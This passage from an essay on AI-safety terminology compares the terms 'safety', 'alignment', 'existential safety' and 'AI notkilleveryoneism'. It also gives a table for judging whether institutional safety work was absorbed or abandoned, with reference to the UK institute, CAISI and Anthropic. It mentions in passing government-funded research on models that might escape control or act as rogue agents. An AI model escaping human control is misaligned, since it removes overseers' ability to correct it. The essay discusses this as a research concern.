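The replies were mostly about how other people would interpret the terms. A commenter called ThomasW said few researchers concluded from the word "safety" that they should build useless systems. More often they thought of self-driving cars that don't crash. He considered that misunderstanding tolerable because it still involves AI causing unintended harm, of which an existential catastrophe is an extreme case. He thought listeners would take "good long-term outcomes" to mean whatever they already wanted, and he knew of no better word than "safety".

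Another commenter, Aleksi Maunu, had trouble thinking of cases where preventing harm would conflict with a good future, but then offered one example, permanent surveillance to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. Someone else added economic stagnation. These are real conflicts, but they have more to do with government policy than with what researchers should call themselves.

Safety advocates have tried several other names:

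- **"AI notkilleveryoneism"** is a deliberately clumsy phrase associated with Yudkowsky. It is almost impossible to misunderstand, and no company would use it to advertise a politer chatbot. It has survived mainly on blogs and social media, since few officials could put it in the title of a grant programme.
- **"Existential safety"** appears in the work of Critch and Krueger. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague, thought in 2022 that "AGI existential safety" was the most popular fairly unambiguous term. He also warned that many people hear "existential" as meaning only extinction, when it covers anything that makes the future far worse than it could have been. It remains a specialists' term.
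- **"Alignment"** was Soares's own choice, though he said its meaning was already slipping. ThomasW called it broken, because OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, which in his view did nothing to reduce existential risk. Bensinger noted that Russell and Christiano each used it in a different sense.

"Alignment" has been by far the most successful of the three, but it has also lost the most precision. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, defines it broadly. *What just happened?*, an essay about the field's record, argues that no widely shared definition of "alignment research" or "AI safety" still picks out work that is dependably good for the world. It recommends better norms and ways of holding researchers to account. That seems wiser than looking for another word, because outsiders who adopt a name tend to broaden it to cover what they were already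 doing.

### Absorbed or abandoned

A name can fall out of use because everybody now does the work, or because people have stopped caring about the work. Suppose a company closes the group that tests its coding agent for dangerous behaviour. A year later, every product team may be running those tests and delaying releases when the agent fails, or nobody may be running them. The organisation chart would look the same in both cases, so we need other evidence to tell which happened.

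| What to check | The rest of the field has absorbed the work | The work has lost support |
|---|---|---|
| Topics the specialists dropped | Other teams publish results on them | Nobody does |
| Money and staff | Spread over ordinary budgets, with the total steady or rising | The total falls |
| Unwelcome test results | They still delay or change a release | They change nothing, or nobody publishes them |
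| The specialist body | It shrinks because others do its job | It shrinks although nobody else does its job |

The official explanation is weaker evidence than any of these, because politicians choose the reasons they give to suit their audience. Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "to supercharge, not suppress", and then funded more research on whether models might escape control.

These signs suggest that the British institute's main work has been neither absorbed nor abandoned. The government gave its own specialists more money and set up a second body to investigate rogue agents. It would have needed those specialists less if AI companies had made safety part of their normal work. The institute's concern with bias is closer to being lost, because the government moved it to a department that no longer exists.

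Safety lost some support at CAISI. Lutnick kept the tests for cyber-attacks and weapons, but his rule about demonstrable risks largely excluded dangers that nobody had yet seen, and he did not propose another body to study them. At the summits, support for safety fell most among political leaders, while the scientific review and the network of institutes continued.

None of the three cases involved absorption, so they can't show what would happen if Russell's proposal were adopted. They are some evidence that specialist work can survive a change of name, at least where a government keeps funding it. Anthropic came closer to absorption when it moved product engineers to reliability work, though it kept the word "safety".
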